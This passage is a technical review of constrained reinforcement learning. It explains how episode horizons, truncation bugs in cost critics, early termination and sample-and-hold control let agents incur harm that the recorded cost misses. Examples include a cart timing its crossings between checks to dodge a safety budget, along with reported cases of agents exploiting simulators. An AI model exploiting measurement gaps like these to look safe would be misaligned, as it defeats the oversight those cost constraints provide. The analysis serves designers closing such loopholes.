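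A terminal cost also has to be large enough. In the method of Thomas and colleagues, an agent that reaches an unsafe state stays there and receives a reward of −C at every step. An action that leads to an unsafe state can earn at most the highest reward, r_max, for H* steps before this begins. Staying safe earns at least the lowest reward, r_min, forever. With a discount factor of γ, staying safe is always better if

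C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^{H*} − r_max.

For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, C must exceed 0.11 if harm follows within 10 steps, 1.7 if it takes up to 100, and 151 if it takes up to 500. The result assumes that the environment is deterministic and that H* is known. In practice, Thomas and colleagues use a learned model to predict 10 steps ahead, without knowing whether 10 exceeds H*. They note that the model's errors can accumulate more over longer predictions.

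A terminal cost adds later harm to the constraint's total but doesn't necessarily forbid it. If the car's certain crash adds 1 to the total and the budget is 25, the agent can still finish every episode at full speed and stay within the budget.

### Ending where safety can continue

A stricter remedy is to require the final state to be in a terminal set, which contains states from which the agent can stay safe. For the car, these are the states where the square of its speed is at most 10 times its distance from the wall. To meet this requirement, the agent has to begin braking by step 90.

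Terminal sets are a standard part of model predictive control (MPC), in which a controller uses a model to plan N steps ahead, carries out the first action and then plans again. Having a safe plan now doesn't guarantee that one will exist at the next step. With a five-step window, the car can find a collision-free plan when it is 9 metres from the wall, but not once it is very close. Recursive feasibility means that if a plan satisfying the constraints exists now, one will exist at every later step.

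A terminal set provides this property if it is control-invariant, which means that from every state in the set, some permitted action keeps the system in the set. If the current plan ends in such a set, the controller can form another valid plan at the next step by reusing the remaining N − 1 actions and adding one that keeps the system in the set. The same argument applies at every later step. *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (2018) uses this kind of induction to prove that a safety check on a learned controller always has a backup available.

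A longer planning window can't replace the terminal set. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) points out that no finite window certifies safety for all future times. If the set changes as a robot discovers new obstacles, each version must be invariant and successive versions must also be compatible.

The main difficulty is finding a suitable set. *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (Lunardi, Fontanari and colleagues, 2026) explains that the states in which the system can remain at rest form a control-invariant set that is often easy to identify. But this set is small, and a robot that must plan to be at rest by the end of every window moves slowly. The set of all states from which the robot can come to rest in M steps is larger, but it is usually impossible to compute exactly for nonlinear systems. Learned approximations lose the guarantee,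 even if they contain only safe states, because they may leave out the states that the robot would have to pass through next.

Lunardi and colleagues show that weaker sets can be enough if the controller requires the planned state to be in the set at other points in the plan, not just at the end. One example is a set that the system may leave as long as it can return after exactly K steps without breaking a constraint. These sets are just as hard to compute exactly, but an approximation is more likely to qualify. In simulations of a six-joint robot arm, the resulting controllers violated constraints less often than existing methods.

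They also provide a fallback for when no new plan exists. The robot continues with its last valid plan, which leads to a state in the learned set. Meanwhile, a second computation, which considers the constraints but ignores performance, searches for a way to bring the robot to rest from that state. This guarantees safety if the robot can stop from every state in the set, the model is accurate and the computation finishes in time. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (2019) similarly follows the old plan, then switches to a known safe controller. The paper proves safety with a chosen probability without proving recursive feasibility.

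Methods that forbid unsafe states at every step also need a terminal set, which defines the states where an episode can safely end. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (2023) works backwards from the last step and marks each state from which the agent can't be sure of avoiding danger. It treats every action at the last step as safe, because nothing after that step counts. Marking all irrecoverable states as unsafe at the start of the calculation would close this gap.

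### Random endings and longer windows for cost

Designers can also make the last step unpredictable. *Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths* (Mandal, Radanović and colleagues, 2023) extends the interpretation of discounting as a survival probability to any random episode length, weighting each step by the probability that the episode lasts that long. The weight of a cost then declines gradually instead of dropping to zero at a known step.

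Suppose the episode length is equally likely to be anything from 500 to 1,500 steps, and an action causes harm 50 steps later. If the agent takes the action at step 1,000, the episode has about a 90% chance of lasting long enough to count the harm. The chance falls to about 50% at step 1,400 and to zero from step 1,450. Harm from the last 50 actions of the longest possible episode still goes uncounted, but only about 5% of episodes reach those steps.

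If the episode instead has a 0.1% chance of ending at every step, costs are weighted on average as they would be under ordinary discounting with a factor of 0.999. An action's later harm can then be counted no matter when the action is taken, but harm that takes 1,000 steps to appear is counted only 37% of the time, so slow damage remains a problem.

As with the survival reading, the agent must not be able to influence when the episode ends, and here it must also not know the ending in advance. *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons* (2025) shows that the policy gradient formula changes if the ending depends on the agent's behavior. An algorithm that ignores this dependence may therefore move the policy in the wrong direction.

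The last remedy is to count cost for longer than reward. If the simulation stops giving reward at step T but counts cost for another D steps, it will record any harm that occurs within D steps of a rewarded action. Harm from actions taken during the extra steps can still go uncounted, but those actions earn no reward, so the agent gains nothing by making them harmful. Twenty extra steps are enough for the car, because by then it will have stopped or hit the wall.

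This requires an upper limit on the delay and a simulator that can continue past the time limit. The designer also has to decide how the agent behaves during the extra steps. If the car is free to brake, the constraint tests whether it could have avoided the wall, but if it has to keep following its usual policy, the constraint tests whether it would have. An agent that stops using the gearbox after step 500 will never record a failure, however long the window. An agent that uses it hard for 499 of the first 500 steps and gently for the rest of the 1,000 still finishes with 1,998 units of wear, just short of failure.

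## How learning algorithms treat the last step

Designers rarely know the ideal terminal cost, V_c(s_T), but an algorithm with a cost critic already estimates it. Using such an estimate in place of costs not yet observed is called bootstrapping. Whether an algorithm bootstraps at the last step depends on how its code records the end of the episode. If the code records it incorrectly, the critic underestimates harm even when the constraint itself has no loophole.

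### Updating the critic

For each step, a simple critic needs the state s_t, the cost c_t and the next state s_{t+1}. It computes a target y and moves its prediction V_c(s_t) part of the way towards it. In the middle of an episode, the target is

y = c_t + γ_c V_c(s_{t+1}).

If the process terminates after step t, there is no future cost to add, so the target is just c_t. If the simulator truncates the episode, the mid-episode formula still applies.

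Suppose a time limit stops the delivery cart one step before it would cross the pedestrian lane. The last step has no cost, and the critic correctly predicts a cost of 1 from the final state. With γ_c = 0.99, the target for the last step should be 0.99. If the code records the time limit as a termination, it uses a target of 0 instead, and the critic learns to predict no cost for driving up to the lane.

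A subtler mistake is to use the value of the wrong state. The simulator resets straight after the time limit, so the next state in memory may be the cart back at its depot. If the critic predicts a cost of 0.2 from the depot, the target becomes 0.198, which has nothing to do with the lane. *rl-triton* (2026) describes a library of fast routines for these calculations. The routines avoid this mistake by taking the value of the final state as a separate input. They also prevent later costs from being carried back across the end of an episode, whether it terminated or was cut short.

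### When a time limit counts as a termination

Suppose the cart incurs an average cost of 0.025 per step, or 25 violations per 1,000 steps, and would continue at that rate forever. With γ_c = 0.99, the correct prediction is 0.025/(1 − 0.99) = 2.5.

Now suppose the code records time limits as terminations, and the critic can't observe the time. If all steps look alike, the critic can learn only a single number, V. In an episode of T steps, T − 1 steps have an average target of c + γ_c V, and the last has an average target of c. The critic settles where its prediction equals the average target:

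V = c + γ_c(1 − 1/T)V,  so  V = c / (1 − γ_c(1 − 1/T)).

| Episode length | Prediction at γ_c = 0.99 (correct value 2.5) | Prediction at γ_c = 0.999 (correct value 25) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 1.26 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 steps | 2.27 | 12.5 |
| 10,000 steps | 2.48 | 22.7 |

If the constraint limits the critic's prediction to 2.5, a cart trained in 1,000-step episodes can commit about 27 violations per 1,000 steps instead of 25. With 100-step episodes, it can commit about 50. Raising γ_c reduces the loophole for late violations but makes the error worse, because more of the correct value then lies beyond the time limit.

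In effect, the mistake replaces γ_c with γ_c(1 − 1/T), as if the process had an extra 1/T chance of ending at every step. For γ_c = 0.99 and 100-step episodes, the discount factor becomes 0.99². The weight on harm 50 steps away then falls from 0.61 to 0.37, the correct weight for harm 100 steps away. Because the error reduces delayed costs the most, a larger multiplier λ, which scales all costs equally, cannot fully offset it.

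The chance of 1/T is only an average. Pardo and colleagues point out that the apparent chance of ending in a given state depends on the policy. If the cart always enters a certain aisle ten steps before the time limit and stays there, the apparent chance of ending there is 1/10 per step. The critic then predicts a cost of 0.23 from the aisle, less than a tenth of the correct value.

A critic that learns from the full sum of recorded costs, without bootstrapping, makes a similar error. For γ_c = 0.99, its average prediction is 2.25 with 1,000-step episodes and 0.93 with 100-step episodes. If the critic also receives the remaining time as an input, it no longer averages over time steps, but the error remains. At the last step it would predict a cost of 0.025, which is correct if the process ends there but a hundred times too low if it continues.

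Leaving out future cost makes a policy look safer than it is, while the same mistake with reward often makes a policy look worse than it is. *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (2026) describes this "truncation bias" for reward in robots that handle objects. If an evaluator scores every timed-out episode as a failure, it underestimates a policy that would have succeeded with more time.

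### Experiments on time limits

In 2017, Pardo and colleagues called it a common mistake to treat time limits as terminations. If the task really ends at the limit, they recommended letting the agent observe the remaining time. If the limit exists only to make training easier, they recommended that the algorithm bootstrap from the final state, which they called partial-episode bootstrapping.

"Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning" compares three agents on a small grid with a reward of 50 in one corner and 20 in another. Each move had a penalty of 1, and episodes ended after three steps or at a goal. An agent that treated the limit as a termination and couldn't observe the time always headed for the nearest goal, even with too few steps left to reach it. An agent that observed the time stayed put when it couldn't reach a goal. An agent that bootstrapped at the limit learned to go for the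 reward of 50, which is the best policy without a time limit.

The error has the same form as the one in the cost calculation. With three-step episodes, the first agent bootstraps on only two-thirds of its moves. By Pardo and colleagues' formula, it values a cell two moves from the larger goal at about 31, but the correct value without a time limit is about 47.5.

They also tested PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, with ten random seeds. They trained simulated one-legged and two-legged robots in 300-step episodes, then let them run for up to a million steps. PPO with bootstrapping at the limit did much better than standard PPO. Even with 200-step training episodes, the one-legged robot learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. In another task, a ball had to push a cube to a series of targets. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough for one target,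 and test episodes lasted 1,000. Bootstrapping again gave much better results.

Another test varied the size of the replay buffer on a grid with a 200-step limit. As an agent's behavior changes, it reaches the time limit in different states, so old records of where episodes ended become misleading. Averaged over 30 seeds, the performance of standard learning fell quickly as the buffer grew, while buffer size made almost no difference to learning with bootstrapping at the limit.

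All these experiments measured reward, so their effect on cost is inferred. The same arithmetic applies because a cost critic obeys the same Bellman equation, but the experiments don't show how many extra violations a constrained agent would commit. A multiplier that responds to recorded episode cost totals could correct part of the error, though those totals also omit any cost after the time limit.

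Current software makes the mistake easier to avoid. OpenAI Gym, for years the standard interface between agents and simulated environments, did not clearly separate termination from truncation. Its successor, described in *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), has a separate signal for each. In the paper's example of a race, if crossing the finish line is a termination, a crash just afterwards does not count against the agent. If it is a truncation, the agent should drive as though the race continued, which is slower but safer.

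An interface only supplies the termination and truncation signals, and each algorithm still has to use them correctly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the distinction between the two the most consequential implementation detail in reinforcement learning. In constrained methods, it applies to both the reward critic and the cost critic, and the correct treatment can differ between them. In the race, reward may stop at the finish line while the car is still heading for a wall, so it can be correct to bootstrap cost but not reward.

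### When the critic has nothing to go on

Bootstrapping helps only if the critic can predict the cost that would follow the final state. The gearbox that fails at 2,000 units of wear never exceeds 1,500 units in a training episode, so the training data contain no failures and no states beyond that point. The critic's prediction there is extrapolated from less worn gearboxes.

Pardo and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs reliable predictions and suggest randomising the initial states. If episodes began with between 0 and 2,000 units of wear, some would include failures, and bootstrapping could pass information about them back to less worn states.

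Another option is to run the simulation for longer and bootstrap less. Kernbach, Elsheikh and colleagues (2026), in *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization*, do this when they train a critic on recorded rewards before the main training begins. To keep the missing part of the sum below a tolerance τ at every step up to T, they extend the run to

T_ext = T + ln(τ(1 − γ)/r_max) / ln γ,

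where r_max is the largest possible reward per step. Applied to a cost of at most 1 per step, with τ = 0.1, the formula requires 688 extra steps at a discount factor of 0.99 and about 9,200 at 0.999. Across 15 simulated robot tasks, the extension reduced the number of steps needed to reach a target reward by 10.4%, including the steps used for pretraining. It doesn't help if γ_c is so low that a distant failure hardly counts.

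### Episodes that end at the first violation

Many simulators end an episode as soon as the agent breaks a rule, so the recorded cost stops at the first breach. A cart gets a cost of 1 whether it would have touched the edge of the pedestrian lane for one step or driven along it for 60. A budget of 25 has no effect, because no episode's cost can exceed 1.

Without discounting, the expected cost now equals the probability of any breach, so a smaller budget, such as 0.05, limits that probability to 5%. But the severity and number of breaches no longer affect the cost. With discounting, late breaches again add little to the cost, and at γ_c = 0.99 a policy that is certain to breach at step 299 still meets a budget of 0.05.

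Ending the episode when the agent breaks a rule can also deter it by taking away its future reward. As with the car in the queue, this deterrent fades near the end of the episode. If future rewards are negative, ending the episode instead encourages the agent to break the rule. Suppose the cart is 60 steps from its dock and receives −1 per step to encourage speed. Driving safely to the dock earns −60 in total, while entering the lane on the first step ends the episode with a total of −1. The optimal policy is therefore to enter the lane at once, unless doing so carries an additional penalty of more than 59.

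*Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021) formalizes this approach and includes such a penalty. It replaces the constrained problem with an unconstrained one, the early-terminated MDP, whose state includes the accumulated, undiscounted cost. Once this cost exceeds the budget C, the process moves to a state it can't leave, and the agent receives a termination reward r_e instead of its usual reward. If r_e is low enough, the optimal policy is the same as in the constrained problem. The analysis assumes a deterministic environment and a fixed horizon.

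This version doesn't have to stop at the first violation, so it can still distinguish one violation from 20. In their experiments, however, Sun and colleagues simplify budgeted tasks by ending the episode as soon as the agent incurs any cost. This works if the agent can do the task without any violation, but they acknowledge that it can fail otherwise.

Early termination can make learning faster because the agent doesn't spend time exploring unsafe states. Sun and colleagues prove this for problems in which the agent can't leave the unsafe region once it has entered. If 40 of 100 states are unsafe, the worst-case loss of reward during learning is at least 100/61 (about 1.6) times as high without early termination. But a cart can drive out of a pedestrian lane, and it never learns to do so if its episodes always end when it enters the lane.

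Ending episodes early also keeps the agent from exploring much of the safe region. In a maze with lava, a randomly moving agent visited far fewer places when touching the lava ended the episode. Sun and colleagues therefore add a learned summary of recent experience to help the policy generalise to unfamiliar states. They report faster learning and better final performance than methods that solve the constrained problem directly.

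In *CaT* (2024), a method for legged robots, a violation ends future reward with a probability that rises with the size of the violation, but the simulation keeps running. Making a large violation smaller therefore raises the robot's expected reward, and the robot gains experience of recovering from violations.

### Violations that shorten the horizon

*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* develops this idea into a constraint on survival. Each step has a continuation probability α, which in the experiments is

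α = exp(−λc),

where c is the cost of the step and λ sets how strongly violations count. (This λ is not a Lagrange multiplier.) The method multiplies both the reward at that step and the discount factor by α. For λ = 0.9, a violation with a cost of 1 has α = 0.41, so the agent loses 59% of its reward at that step and of the value of everything afterwards. A second violation removes 59% of what is left. The simulator does not reset, so repeated violations still count.

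The theory assumes that rewards are never negative. Suppose an agent receives 1 at every step forever, with a discount factor of 0.99. Its return is 100 without a violation and 41 if it commits one at step 0. If it receives −1 at every step instead, the returns are −100 and −41, so the violation increases its return. Adding a constant η to every reward can fix this, and in this example η must be greater than 1.

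Adding a constant η to every reward changes which policy is best here, because the agent collects the constant only while it survives. In ordinary discounted problems without termination, the best policy would stay the same. *Stochastic Decision Horizons* proves that η acts as the Lagrange multiplier for the survival constraint. In the paper's main application, simulated human walking, the reward already includes such a constant because it is 1 minus muscular effort.

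Late violations still have little effect under this method, and beyond a certain point, greater severity makes little difference. For λ = 0.9, a cost of 5 removes 99% of later value, so a cost of 50 can remove only slightly more. A 10% chance of a cost of 10 and a 10% chance of a cost of 1,000 both leave a survival probability of about 90%, although the expected costs are 1 and 100. The paper proves that, in general, this survival probability places no upper limit on expected cost.

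It tests two algorithms on eight Safety Gymnasium tasks, with five training runs per task. AS-SAC treats the loss of survival as the end of the agent's decisions, while VT-MPO stops only the reward. Some of the benchmark's rewards are negative, so both algorithms add η = 0.1 to the reward during training, which makes it non-negative only if it was at least −0.1. The table shows the average cost per episode after a million training steps, where the limit is 25. It also includes results for MPO, the unconstrained algorithm on which VT-MPO is based.

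| Task | VT-MPO | AS-SAC | MPO, no constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1.3 | 0.4 | 254 |
| HalfCheetah | 1.6 | 0.2 | 979 |
| Hopper | 0.2 | 3.5 | 410 |
| Humanoid | 0.3 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| RacecarCircle | 7.3 | 22.6 | 10.8 |
| PointPush | 13.4 | 80.7 | 36.3 |
| PointGoal | 59.6 | 57.6 | 56.5 |
| CarButton | 303 | 311 | 250 |

VT-MPO met the limit on six tasks and AS-SAC on five. However, unconstrained MPO met it on Humanoid and RacecarCircle. Both methods succeeded most clearly on the three locomotion tasks at the top, where they reduced costs from the hundreds to less than 4. On PointGoal and CarButton, neither method had a lower cost than unconstrained MPO.

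*Stochastic Decision Horizons* relates this pattern to how cost is distributed across runs. If the cost accumulated by a random time, as in the survival reading of discounting, has an exponential distribution with mean τ, the survival probability is 1/(1 + λτ), so limiting either the mean or the survival probability also limits the other. The costs of unconstrained agents came close to this distribution on Ant and HalfCheetah. On CarButton, the fitted curve implies that about four-fifths of runs had no cost by the random time and the rest had a lot, so the survival probability is a poor guide to the mean cost.

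After three million training steps, AS-SAC reached an average cost of 23.3 on PointGoal while earning a high reward. On CarButton, its cost fell to 4.0, but its reward was slightly negative. Changing λ didn't produce both a low cost and a high reward on CarButton either. In million-step runs with a fixed λ, AS-SAC had a cost of 232 and a reward of 11.3 at λ = 0.005. Both were zero at λ = 0.1, and at λ = 0.2 the cost rose to 143 with almost no reward.

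## Violations between two control steps

Even a constraint that weights every step equally measures cost only at those steps, so the delivery cart can also break a rule between one step and the next without being detected.

### Measuring, choosing and holding

A digital controller measures the state, chooses an action, holds that action constant for Δ seconds, and then measures again. Engineers call this sample-and-hold control, and Δ is the control period. On real hardware, the timing within each period can vary. *The Open Ant* (2026) describes a research robot that interacts with its environment at a fixed frequency, but its delay between a motor command and the next sensor reading depends on how long the agent takes to decide.

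A held action can cause a violation because it was right for the last measured state, and the state has since changed. The car from the horizon example drives at 10 metres per second and needs 10 metres to stop. Suppose it measures its distance to the wall every 0.1 seconds and brakes as soon as it measures 10 metres or less. If it measures 10.01 metres, it drives on at full speed until the next measurement, starts to brake at 9.01 metres and hits the wall at about 3 metres per second.

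Bahati, Ong and Ames (2023), in *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions*, simulated a related problem in which a car follows a slower one and has to keep a safe distance. Their controller would keep the car safe if it could update its action continuously. When it held each action until the next update and the car started exactly at the edge of the safe region, the car left that region at every sampling frequency they show. They prove that, under some regularity conditions, sampling fast enough makes the excursion as small as desired, though it may still not be zero.

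A violation between two checks can also go unrecorded. Bahati and colleagues point out that designs based on discrete time steps guarantee safety only at the sampling instants. Even a method with a continuous-time guarantee can lose it when implemented. *OcclusionCBF* (2026) steers robots among moving obstacles that the robots can't yet see, and its theory covers every moment of a look-ahead interval. However, the implementation enforces the constraints only at a finite set of moments, and the paper acknowledges that this does not rule out violations in between.

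### How far a system can stray between two safe checks

Suppose the cart's position x must stay at or below L, the edge of the pedestrian lane, and the cart is within this limit at two consecutive checks. To enter the lane between those checks, it has to cross the edge, stop and come back within Δ seconds. If its acceleration is at most a, it can go only a short distance past the edge in that time.

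Let e(t) = x(t) − L be the distance by which the cart is over the limit t seconds after the first check. Now define

g(t) = e(t) − (a/2) t(Δ − t).

The second derivative of g is the cart's acceleration plus a, which is never negative. That makes g convex, so its graph never rises above the straight line between its endpoints. At t = 0 and t = Δ the subtracted term is zero and e is at most zero, so g is at most zero at both ends and everywhere in between. Therefore

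x(t) − L ≤ (a/2) t(Δ − t) ≤ aΔ²/8,

with the largest possible excursion halfway between the checks.

The bound is about 6 millimetres for a = 5 metres per second squared and Δ = 0.1 seconds, and about 16 centimetres for the same a and Δ = 0.5 seconds. Halving the control period cuts the bound to a quarter.

A controller that holds its actions can reach this bound. Suppose the cart crosses the edge at a check, moving outward at aΔ/2, and accelerates inward as hard as it can. At the next check it is back at the edge, moving inward at the same speed. If it then accelerates outward just as hard for one period, it returns to the edge at the following check, and the cycle can repeat. The cart spends half its time in the pedestrian lane, but it is exactly at the limit at every check, so no violation is recorded. At ten checks per second it never goes more than 6 millimetres past the edge, which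 hardly matters for a pedestrian lane but could matter for a surgical tool.

Bahati and colleagues instead bound how much the state can change after a measurement. If the state changes at a rate of at most B, it changes by at most BΔ before the next measurement. For the position of a car with a top speed of 10 metres per second, that is 1 metre at Δ = 0.1 seconds. This is much larger than 6 millimetres because the bound holds even if the car is outside the limit at the next check.

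The same reasoning works for the shape of a path. *Constraint-Aware Mesh Refinement Method by Reachability Set Envelope of Curvature Bounded Paths* (2024) uses a limit on how sharply a vehicle can turn to bound where it can be between two planned points. For a gentle turn of radius R between points a distance ℓ apart, the path bulges from the straight line by about ℓ²/(8R). A vehicle at speed v covers ℓ = vΔ between checks, and its sideways acceleration is a = v²/R, so the bulge is about aΔ²/8, as before.

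This bound applies to position and assumes a limit on acceleration, which a collision can exceed by a wide margin. For a speed limit, the excess between two compliant checks can reach aΔ/2, or 0.25 metres per second in the example with Δ = 0.1. The agent would have to speed up and slow down again within one control period, which can't happen if acceleration stays constant while an action is held. In a legged robot, acceleration usually varies during a held action because the feet strike the ground and the joints swing.

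Finally, both checks have to satisfy the same limit. Suppose the cart passes the corner of a shelf in a straight line at 3 metres per second, with checks 0.1 seconds apart. The cart is in front of the shelf at one check and beside it at the next. Both positions are clear, but the line between them can cut up to 11 centimetres into a right-angled corner, even without acceleration. *Improved Corner Cutting Constraints for Mixed-Integer Motion Planning of a Differential Drive* (2025) addresses this problem in route planning for a small vehicle. It treats the vehicle as moving in a straight line between consecutive positions and adds constraints to keep that line clear of obstacles.

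### Narrow hazards and fast agents

A hazard with free space on both sides is easier to miss, because the agent doesn't have to turn back. Suppose a forbidden strip is 0.2 metres wide, and each check that finds the cart in the strip records a cost of 1. A cart at speed v spends 0.2/v seconds in the strip, so if its timing is random, the average recorded cost per crossing is

0.2 / (vΔ).

The table gives the results for Δ = 0.1, counting the edges as part of the strip.

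| Speed (m/s) | Time in the strip (s) | Average recorded cost | Lowest possible recorded cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.067 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.4 | 0 |

Raising the cart's speed from 1 to 3 metres per second cuts the average recorded cost to a third, although the cart crosses the strip just as often and carries nine times as much kinetic energy. The average falls because a cost per step measures time spent in the hazard, and the faster cart spends a third as much time there. A continuous sensor would give the same ratio, so sampling does not cause the drop. If the designer cares about the number of crossings or the force of an impact, a cost per step is the wrong measure at any sampling rate.

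Sampling becomes a separate problem when the cart travels more than the width of the strip in one control period, here at speeds above 2 metres per second. At 3 metres per second, the checks are 0.3 metres apart. With random timing, two-thirds of crossings are recorded once and the rest not at all. But an agent that controls its timing can arrange for the last check before the strip to happen when the cart is within 0.1 metres of the near edge. The cart is then past the strip by the next check, so the recorded cost is zero.

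The cart can time a crossing to fall between two checks by driving at 2.8 instead of 3 metres per second for up to ten steps, which delays it by less than a tenth of a second. With a budget of 25, it can cross about 12 times at 1 metre per second and about 37 times on average at 3 metres per second with random timing. With controlled timing, it can cross any number of times, even with a budget of zero.

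An agent needs only its position and speed to exploit the gap between control steps, and most robots observe both. It doesn't need the step number, which many of the loopholes in discounting and episode limits depend on. A policy that applies the same rule at every step can therefore do this. The agent may also learn it gradually through trial and error, since the recorded cost already falls as the cart speeds up.

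The robot's size can keep some violations from being missed. If the cart is 0.3 metres long and the cost applies whenever any part of it overlaps the strip, the strip is effectively 0.5 metres wide, and every crossing at 3 metres per second is recorded at least once. The cart's length makes no difference if the cost depends only on the position of its centre.

### Motion that looks still

Regular checks can also misrepresent repeated motion, an effect called aliasing. If a robot arm vibrates ten times per second and the controller measures its position equally often, the arm is at the same point of its swing at each measurement, so it seems to stand still. At nine vibrations per second, it would seem to swing once per second. Checks Δ seconds apart can reliably identify a vibration only if its frequency is below 1/(2Δ), which is five per second for Δ = 0.1.

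The cart that goes back and forth over the edge of the lane is right at this limit. It completes one cycle every two control periods, and the checks catch it only as it crosses the edge. A controller can't command anything faster, because it changes its action only once per period. Faster vibrations have to come from the machine itself, for example a flexible joint. They also need large accelerations to be dangerous. An arm that swings 5 centimetres to either side ten times per second accelerates at up to about 200 metres per second squared.

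### Steps inside steps

A simulator also advances in steps, usually several per decision. Researchers call these smaller steps substeps, and they call holding one action over several of them action repeat or frame skip. *Deep Dive into Model-free Reinforcement Learning for Biological and Robotic Systems* (2024) recommends spacing the agent's decisions further apart than the substeps, and warns that careless choices can produce unrealistic policies.

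*design decisions*, a guide to training environments based on the simulation framework SOFA, explains that smaller physics steps make a simulation more stable and accurate but take more computation. Simulating one second takes 10 steps of 0.1 seconds or 1,000 steps of 0.001 seconds. Menlo's *reinforcement learning simulation training environment*, which trains policies for robot legs, runs four 5-millisecond physics steps per decision, so the policy acts 50 times per second. It also delays some joint readings by up to two steps to imitate the real robot, so a check that uses those readings can reflect an earlier state.

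At 50 decisions per second, checking once per control step misses little of a smooth motion. With an acceleration of 5 metres per second squared, the bound aΔ²/8 is only a quarter of a millimetre, and the cart would need to travel faster than 10 metres per second to cross the 0.2-metre strip between two checks. Short contacts are easier to miss. If a robot bumps into something for 5 milliseconds and the simulator checks for contact only at the end of each 20-millisecond control step, it has a one-in-four chance of recording the bump.

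A simulator could catch violations between control steps by adding up cost over all the substeps. Otherwise, action repeat lengthens the gap between checks. If a designer halves the number of decisions to speed up training and reads the cost once per decision, the gap doubles and the possible overshoot quadruples.

### How often a benchmark reads the cost

Safety-Gymnasium (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the benchmark that Tetteh and Fleming used, defines its cost functions on transitions from one state to the next. The robot incurs a cost when it enters a hazard area, touches a pillar, touches or displaces a fragile vase, or crosses a boundary wall from the inside.

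By default, Safety-Gymnasium runs ten physics steps for every environment step. The example program in Safety-Gymnasium's *Basic Usage* receives one cost value per action and sums these values over up to 1,000 actions. OmniSafe's *Safety Gymnasium Environment*, which connects the benchmark to a library of algorithms, also passes on one cost per action. An algorithm therefore receives one cost value for every ten physics steps.

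The documentation of the simulation settings doesn't specify whether that number reflects all ten physics steps or only the state after the last one. The difference matters most for harm that leaves no trace. A check after the last physics step can detect a vase left out of place, but it misses a brief touch or a pass through a hazard that ended earlier.

The number of physics steps per action can also be set to vary at random, up to the maximum of ten. By default it is always ten, so the agent is checked at regular intervals. MetaUrban's *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information*, the documentation of a simulator for city streets, describes the same pattern. After each environment step, the program reports a cost, which is 1 for a crash.

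So in both benchmarks the agent's record has one entry per decision. This makes violations between entries possible in principle, but how many occur depends on how fast the agents move, how large the hazards are and what the simulator does within each step.

### Agents that exploited coarse time steps

Some of the clearest cases come from evolved creatures rather than learning agents. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand anecdotes, chosen from 90 submissions, from researchers whose evolutionary algorithms surprised them. These algorithms make random changes to a population of designs and keep the ones with the highest score, or fitness. Because the anecdotes were selected, they show that such exploits happen but not how often.

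In one case, the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures to swim. His simulator used Euler's method, which assumes that everything keeps changing at its current rate until the next time step. The documentation of f1tenth-gym-jax, a racing simulator that offers the same method, gives the formula:

z_{k+1} = z_k + Δt f(z_k, u_k).

Here z_k is the state at physics step k, u_k is the action, f gives the rate of change and Δt is the length of the physics step.

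This method can add energy that has no physical source. For a weight on a frictionless spring, each step multiplies the energy by 1 + (ωΔt)², where ω is 2π times the number of oscillations per second and Δt is the length of the step. With steps of 1 millisecond, the energy grows by about 4% per second at one oscillation per second, and by a factor of 2.7 per second at five. Longer steps increase the error. With steps of 10 milliseconds, the energy grows by about 48% per second even at one oscillation per second.

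Fast motion therefore causes the largest errors, and the swimming creatures evolved to exploit them. Lehman and colleagues report that some creatures twitched small body parts very quickly and gained "free energy" that drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

In soft-robot simulations by Nick Cheney and colleagues, a violation also occurred between two time steps. To save computation, the simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. Evolution reduced the robots to only a few cells, which made the time step long enough for their lowest cells to sink into the ground before the simulator detected the collision. The simulator then pushed the cells out with a strong upward force, and the robots used these pushes to vibrate across the ground. The researchers fixed this by increasing the damping on contact with the ground, raising the minimum robot size and changing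 how the simulator calculated the time step.

Neither case involved a cost constraint. Both populations were selected only for fitness, and sinking into the ground was useful because it produced movement, not because it hid harm.

Reinforcement learning agents have exploited simulators too. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a more recent collection of anecdotes, describes two teams of agents that learned to play hide-and-seek. The seekers learned to get past the hiders' walls by riding on boxes, which exploited a bug in the physics. In work on *The Open Ant*, an agent learned a behavior that earned a high reward in simulation but that the researchers could not reproduce on the physical robot. They suggest that such policies may exploit errors in how a simulator models motion or contact. Both examples concern only reward, and neither account attributes the fault to the length of a time step.

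*The Open Ant* recommends learning directly on hardware to avoid such exploits. This removes errors in the simulated physics, but violations between checks can still go unnoticed, because a real robot also records cost only when it takes a measurement.

Two anecdotes from Lehman and colleagues are closer to how an agent might get around a budget, although neither involves time steps. In one, an algorithm for repairing software had a limit on its programs' processor time. It produced programs that slept forever, which used no processor time. In the other, an algorithm had to bring a simulated aircraft to a stop while keeping the mechanical stress low. It used a force so large that the calculation overflowed and registered the force as zero, which earned a perfect score. In both cases the measured quantity stayed low while the thing it was supposed to measure did not. But both limits were part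 of the fitness score, so these were not cost constraints either.

The one case with separate constraints involves a trajectory optimiser, which calculates a path from a known model instead of learning from experience. *Successive Convexification for Trajectory Optimization with Continuous-Time Constraint Satisfaction* (2024) compares a method that enforces constraints at all times with one that enforces them only at selected points, or nodes. In one problem, a vehicle had to avoid fixed obstacles and keep the size of its acceleration above a minimum. The node-only method produced a plan that fell below this minimum between nodes. The final value of the quantity being minimised was 5.06 for this plan and 47.91 for the plan that satisfied the constraints throughout.

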